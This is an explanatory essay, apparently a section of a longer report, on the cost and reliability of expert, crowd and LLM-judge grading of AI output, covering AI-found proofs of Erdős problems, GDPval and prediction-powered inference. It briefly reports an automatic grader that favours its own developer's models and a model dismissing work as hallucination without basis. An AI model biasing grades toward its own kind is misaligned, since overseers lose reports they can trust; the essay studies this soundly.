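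Two mathematical results from 2026 involved the same sort of expectation, although specialists accepted both. The first is problem 1196 in the online list of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers, such as the primes, in which no member divides another. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi considered the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of such a set. They asked whether, when no member is below x, this sum is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows.

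Specialists had generally started as Erdős did in 1935, by turning the sum into a question about how often random whole numbers have certain factors. The best bound that Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on these sets, had proved this way was about 1.4. In April 2026 an amateur obtained a proof of the full statement from GPT-5.4 Pro, which skipped that first step.

The proof uses the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in number theory. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For any n, the sum of Λ(q) over all divisors q of n is log n. The fractions Λ(q)/log n therefore sum to 1 and can serve as probabilities for a random walk. Each step picks a divisor q of the current n with probability Λ(q)/log n and divides n by q.

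From 12, the walk divides by 2 to reach 6 with probability log 2/log 12, or 28%. It divides by 4 to reach 3 with the same probability, and by 3 to reach 4 with probability 44%. Each number it reaches divides all the earlier ones, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set, in which no member divides another. If the walk starts at a suitably random and very large number, its chance of visiting a given member a is close to 1/(a log a). These chances add up to at most 1, so the sum of 1/(a log a) over the set is at most 1, apart from a small error.

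A number theorist can follow this argument in an afternoon, but GPT-5.4 Pro's original text was much harder to follow. Lichtman described the raw output as quite poor. He and Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, worked through the argument and shortened it. An amateur would have had little basis for accepting or rejecting the original text.

The second result concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. In 1946, Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs for some constant c, which grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so the exponent must tend to 1 as n grows. Most specialists believed him, and much of the work on the problem went into trying to prove the conjecture.

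OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that reach n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ above zero. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many considered the disproof the most significant AI result in mathematics up to then. A week later, human researchers adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, which they could hardly have done without understanding it.

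In both cases the specialists' expectations had affected where they searched, but they accepted the proof once they could read it, even when they disliked the experience. Gowers says that GPT-5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on, and that it felt "not particularly pleasant to have the rug pulled".

Neither result is an example of an expert rejecting a correct answer. Among the other experiments on experts, the HealthTap study comes closest, because physicians who knew that GPT-3 had written the answers may have given some correct ones low ratings. There is little direct evidence that experts reject correct answers for being unconventional, and AlphaGo's move remains the clearest illustration.

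### Answers in a form nobody wants to read

An evaluator may also reject a correct answer because it takes too much effort to read. OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, is a dense 166-page manuscript. The mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe that it is technically correct, but Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

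Some experts might give up on a hard-to-read manuscript before they finish it. A senior colleague of a mathematician who wrote about OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts for The Conversation tried to read one on a problem that had long interested him. He found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had asked him to referee it, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*.

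The referee may have been right to reject the paper, whether or not the proof is correct, because an unreadable paper isn't worth a journal's readers' time. But the rejection is misleading if a developer treats it as a judgment of the mathematics. A reward model trained on such judgments would learn to penalize unfamiliar arguments as well as bad writing. First Proof's rule against failing a correct proof for bad writing alone helps to avoid this.

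Language models can be dismissive too. The same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and it called the work a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. It is still unknown whether the model was right.

### When a strict reader is right

There are good reasons to be suspicious of unconventional answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 of Erdős's open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and Lean to check the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The paper also discusses Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. The public hears about the unit-distance proof but not about the failed attempts.

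Models also make the usual mistake when a problem is unconventional. The person who wrote one unsolved FrontierMath problem thinks that models fail on it because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had come across the same assumption in his own research, and when he tried to prove it, he found that the truth was more subtle.

Suppose a system confidently presents a proof for each of 1,000 open problems, and 30 of the proofs are correct, in line with Astra's 3%. A lenient referee accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. A strict referee, who distrusts anything unfamiliar, accepts 70% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones.

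| Right proofs among 1,000 | Referee | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Lenient | 27 | 97 |
| 30 | Strict | 21 | 10 |
| 900 | Lenient | 810 | 10 |
| 900 | Strict | 630 | 1 |

When 30 of the proofs are right, the strict referee rejects six of them and 87 wrong ones, while most of the proofs the lenient referee accepts are wrong. When 900 are right, the strict referee rejects 180 more right proofs than the lenient one, but only nine more wrong ones. If both errors are equally bad, strictness is better when fewer than about 31% of the proofs are right.

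Accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one rarely do equal harm. A mathematician who builds on a false theorem can waste months, whereas a rejected proof can go to another referee. Wrong answers in medicine can injure people. Where false acceptances do more harm, strict grading can be worthwhile even when somewhat more than 31% of the answers are correct. In training data, false rejections may do more harm, because graders who consistently reject one kind of correct answer teach the model to stop giving it.

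The share of correct answers also depends on how answers are filtered before a referee sees them. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems (roughly 9%), and the company published only those. More of them will probably fail as people read them, but a referee who started from Astra's 3% would be much too harsh on manuscripts selected this way, especially those with complete Lean proofs.

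## What expert judgment costs and where to spend it

AI companies increasingly pay people by the hour to read the proofs and manuscripts that models now produce in bulk, and recruitment platforms find these readers. One platform, Mercor, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 for clients that have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, gives the rates in Mercor's own advertisements. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays rates that Bloomberg reported in October 2026.

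| Who | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Dermatologist | up to $250 | Mint |
| Doctors on Mercor | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers on Mercor | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineer | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Average expert on Mercor | $111 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer in the US | $31 | Dagens PS |
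| Simple labelling tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |

Many of these rates are offers in job advertisements, and some people earn much less. According to Dagens PS, one company promised 26 euros an hour or more for labelling data in Swedish, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as 3 euros.

AI companies pay more than the experts receive. Mercor says it pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year if it does so every day, and its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June. Clients therefore pay very roughly $1.40 for each dollar that reaches an expert. They don't always get an expert's opinion for that money. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told Mint that it had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI.

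The time a judgment takes varies even more than the pay. The contracts professors took about 45 seconds to choose between two short answers, and the physicians in *CQA-EVAL* took about four minutes to rate a whole answer. Hwang and colleagues paid their five annotators $31 an hour on average, no more than the average AI trainer earns, although four of them had doctorates. Ranking three research reports took them 45 to 50 minutes, or about $25 per ranking and $8 for each pair of reports. Rating the reports metric by metric added three more tasks per report.

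### GDPval: an hour or more per comparison

Grading takes longest when the answer is a complete piece of professional work. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, to turn assignments from their own work into tasks for AI models. The professionals averaged 14 years of experience. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation then compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

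Each comparison took over an hour on average. A grader seeing a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, compared with the 404 minutes a professional needed to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that this first review cost $86, based on the median wage for each occupation, but acknowledge that people this experienced probably cost more. At Mercor's average rate, 109 minutes would cost about $200.

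Testing one model took 1,980 comparisons, because the team collected three attempts at each task and had three people grade each attempt. At one hour per comparison, they would cost about $94,000 at the study's wage estimates and $220,000 at Mercor's average rate.

The same figures show when it pays for a professional to review a model's work at all. Suppose that the professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time to do the task by hand and w the chance that the model's work is good enough, the expected time is

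M + R + (1 − w)H

A professional can review a model's work and redo it if it is bad. Because the model takes only minutes, this is faster than working alone when the model's win rate against professionals exceeds the ratio of review time to time spent working alone, which is 109/404, or 27%. GPT-4o beat the human professional 12.5% of the time, so on these assumptions using it made the work slower. GPT-5, at 39%, cut the time by about 12%. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

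Two graders agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. If every comparison had a right answer, nobody called ties and graders erred independently, that rate would imply that each grader was right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%. Some comparisons surely had no right answer. Other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost and preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings.

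OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, five points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Two people guessing would agree at least 50% of the time on this measure, so the automatic grader achieved at most about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. Under the same assumptions as before, it would have been right about 74% of the time.

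That average also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automatic grader could not grade reliably because, for example, they required internet access or programming languages other than Python. The grader agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

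### One expert or eleven non-experts

The prices and accuracies in this comparison are invented. An expert charges $100 for a verdict and is right 90% of the time. Non-experts charge $10 each, so a majority vote of eleven costs $110. In the middle column, the non-experts' errors are independent. In the last column, their errors are correlated enough that the eleven are worth only three independent judges, which is roughly the effect of a 0.3 correlation.

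| Each non-expert is right | Eleven, independent errors | Eleven, worth three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 65% |
| 68% | 90% | 76% |
| 70% | 92% | 78% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% |

If the eleven members make independent errors, the crowd matches the expert once each member is right about 68% of the time. With correlated errors, that figure rises to about 80%. If all eleven always made the same mistakes, the crowd would be no more accurate than one member, so each would have to be as accurate as the expert.

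The tenfold price gap overstates the savings from using non-experts. The average Mercor expert earns 3.6 times as much as the average AI trainer, so if both need the same time, one expert costs as much as three or four non-experts. For three non-experts to match the expert, each would have to be right 80% of the time, even if their errors were independent.

In studies that compared real prices, crowd workers compared well with experts on close-reading tasks. In *Calpric* (2020), ten Mechanical Turk workers and ten law students labeled passages from privacy policies. The labels that passed the study's acceptance rule were 98% accurate for the workers and 99% for the students, and each accepted label from the workers cost about one-ninth as much. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), workers judged whether a sentence expressed a particular medical relation, and using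 fifteen workers per sentence cost two-thirds as much as using the experts. In both studies, the workers could find the answer in the text, which the non-experts in GPQA could not do.

### Sending the disputed answers to an expert

Seven of the annotation managers in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. A developer in that position can save the expert for the hard cases. In the simplest version, three non-experts judge each answer. The developer accepts their verdict if it is unanimous and otherwise asks an expert, whose verdict is final. With the invented prices and independent errors, and if every answer is equally hard, the results are:

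| Each non-expert is right | Answers sent to the expert | Cost per answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | $102 | 86% |
| 70% | 63% | $93 | 91% |
| 85% | 38% | $68 | 96% |

Adding non-experts who are right 60% of the time costs more than using the expert alone and produces worse verdicts. If the non-experts are right 85% of the time, adding them cuts the cost by a third, and the final verdicts are more accurate than the expert's.

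An expert who sees only the items that split the cheap judges will miss any mistake they all make. Kohli's nine LLM judges were all wrong on 51 items and all right on only 290. If the nine chose the same wrong label each time, 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong, and the expert would have caught none of those errors. Also sending the expert a random sample of the unanimous verdicts would at least show how common such errors are.

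Disputed answers can also be hard for experts. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), the preprint of the lung ultrasound study, reports that specialists' agreement was 89% on clips the crowd had labelled correctly and 60% on clips it had got wrong. One specialist's verdict is therefore least reliable on the clips where the crowd most needs help, so a developer may have to pay for several verdicts.

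A developer who uses LLM judges can escalate a comparison when a judge is unsure, instead of when judges disagree. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) passes such comparisons to another LLM judge and sets the confidence threshold to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with humans. Confident mistakes still get through. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a test by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three low-priced LLM judges repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. Jev is a model that returns verdicts and probabilities instead of text. Trying Jev first saved money, but the combination was barely more accurate than the best single judge.

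Physicians' past decisions on similar cases may be a better guide than a model's own confidence to which cases need an expert. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a language model to group the treatments in a patient's history into lines of therapy, the successive stages of treatment. The researchers estimated the reliability of each of the model's answers from how many similar cases physicians had already decided and how consistently. Physicians reviewed the cases with the lowest estimated reliability first, and the model used their decisions as precedents. In a simulation, this method reduced the remaining error to 5% with 28% less review than choosing cases by the model's stated confidence, and 46% less than choosing them at random.

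### Experts write the criteria, and others apply them

Experts can also do their work once, in advance, by writing a rubric for each question, as the HealthBench physicians did. The developer tests the rubric on a few answers, and non-experts or a model then apply it to every later answer. Two hours of an expert's time at Mercor's average rate cost $222, which is about $22 per answer for ten answers and 22 cents per answer for 1,000.

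Saving on expert grading depends on criteria that leave little to interpretation. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates AI health assistants, breaks its criteria into small yes-or-no questions that software applies. Six experts who had not helped write the questions agreed with its grades at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing method that scored answers more broadly. The kappa was exactly 1 in one of the four categories, which suggests that some categories held few or easy cases.

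People who apply someone else's rubric can miss what its writers meant. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a co-author who had not worked with the community participants labelled images using rubrics that drew on the participants' views, and read one criterion as forbidding any embellishment, which its designer had not intended. When cheap judges apply a rubric, their shared mistakes matter less if the rubric covers those points. But a mistake in the rubric affects every answer graded with it, as the wrong answer keys in FrontierMath did.

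Dorm and Vesterbacka reversed the roles for Redpine's biomedical questions, with models writing the answer keys and experts reviewing them. Before an expert's correction took effect, a model regraded three test answers against the corrected key. If their scores moved too far, the original key stayed and the researchers logged the failed edit. The rule stops a careless edit from making a question too easy, but it could also preserve an error that the expert had spotted.

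### Checking an LLM judge on a small expert sample

If an LLM judge will do most of the grading, experts can first grade a sample of the same answers. The developer compares the two sets of verdicts, revises the judge's instructions, and tests the judge again on answers that neither the judge nor the developer has used before.

*AI Consilium* (2026) argues for making this check separately for each criterion. It cites a study by Williams and colleagues, who compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria and found that even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. Combining the judges into a jury helped little. The check should also cover each model separately, because GDPval's automatic grader had lower agreement on OpenAI's own best models than on average.

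A small random sample gives little evidence about the errors that matter most, which are wrong answers that the LLM judge accepts. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and an expert grades 50 of its answers. About five will be wrong. Even if the judge rejects all five, it could still be accepting up to 45% of wrong answers, at the 95% confidence level, because a judge that accepts 45% of them would reject all five about one time in 20.

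*CLExEval* (2026) avoids this by collecting failures on purpose. It assembled 142 clinical-case outputs that human experts had scored 0.25 or lower, then measured how often LLM judges scored them 0.75 or higher even when the judges had the correct diagnosis. A judge that accepted none of the 142 known failures would probably accept no more than about 2% of others like them. This estimate is useful only if the known failures resemble those the model will make later, and a new model may fail in new ways.

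Adding more LLM judges cannot replace the expert sample. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested whether ten judges could show that one set of answers was better than another, using 100 pairs at a time. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of the trials, compared with 52% when counting each pair once.

### Correcting cheap labels with a few expert ones

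An expert sample can also correct the LLM judge's average score. The method is called prediction-powered inference, after *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The developer takes a large set of answers with cheap labels only, and a small random set with both cheap and expert labels. The small set shows how far the cheap labels are off on average, and the developer adds that difference to the cheap score. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in this form:

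estimate = (λ/U) Σ g + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg)

Here g is an answer's cheap label and Z is its expert label. The first sum runs over the U answers with only cheap labels, and the second over the L answers with both. λ sets how much weight the cheap labels get. At λ = 0 the estimate is the experts' average, and at λ = 1 it is the cheap average plus the average correction. For any fixed λ, the cheap labels' bias enters the two sums with opposite signs and cancels on average.

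Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts grade another 200, chosen at random, and pass 140 of them (70%), while the judge passes 156 of the same 200 (78%). The judge's pass rate on this sample is 8 points higher than the experts', so with λ = 1, the corrected pass rate is 80 − 8 = 72%.

The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate's variance has two parts: the variance of the judge's labels divided by their number, and the variance of the differences between judge and expert divided by the number of expert labels. If the judge and the experts differ on 24 of the 200 answers, the standard error is about 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for the 200 expert labels alone. Experts working alone would have to grade about 360 answers to reach 2.4 points,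 so at $100 per answer the judge's labels save about $16,000.

This design can remove a mistake that all the cheap judges share from the average score, because the mistake shows up in the expert sample. A developer can therefore use it to score a model. But it does not correct individual verdicts, so a reward model trained on the 10,000 cheap labels would still learn the mistake. Errors that the experts share also remain, because the method assumes their labels are correct.

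Adding cheap labels that are nearly random can make the estimate worse than using expert labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for a version of the method that chooses λ from the data. For the cheap labels to help, their correlation with the expert labels must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. That threshold is 0.58 for 10 expert labels, 0.33 for 22 and 0.10 for 200.

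Expert labels also need not be spread evenly across answers. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for choosing which answers to send to the expensive rater. The savings depend partly on whether the cheaper rater makes more errors on some kinds of answer than others, because otherwise there is nothing to target.

Redpine's October 2026 evaluation shows how much the choice of answers can matter. Dorm and Vesterbacka wanted to know how many more of the required claims an AI agent states when it can use Redpine's product as well as web search. Their LLM judge graded all 179 questions. The three experts all graded the same 22, and each graded six more alone.

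| Estimate of the gain from Redpine's product | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, 179 questions | +10.0 | +5.8 to +14.2 |
| Experts, 22 questions | +24.9 | +11.6 to +38.2 |
| Prediction-powered estimate for all 179 | +15.5 | −1.9 to +33.0 |

The 22 questions happened to favour the product. The LLM judge's scores showed a gain of 29.9 points on them, three times the 10.0 points for the whole set. Applying the simple correction to these questions alone gives 10.0 + (24.9 − 29.9), or a gain of 5.0 points. The published estimate of 15.5 also uses the 18 extra questions and weights each question by how many others it represents. The interval for that estimate includes zero, so the expert labels support the direction of the gain but do not confirm its size.

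Dorm and Vesterbacka trace the wide interval to the 88 questions on which the judge found no difference between the two versions of the agent. The experts graded only two of these, so each represented 44 questions, a quarter of the whole set. If the experts found a 40-point gain on one of the two, that alone would add about 10 points to the estimate. A few more expert labels on those 88 questions would probably have narrowed the interval more than the same number on other questions.
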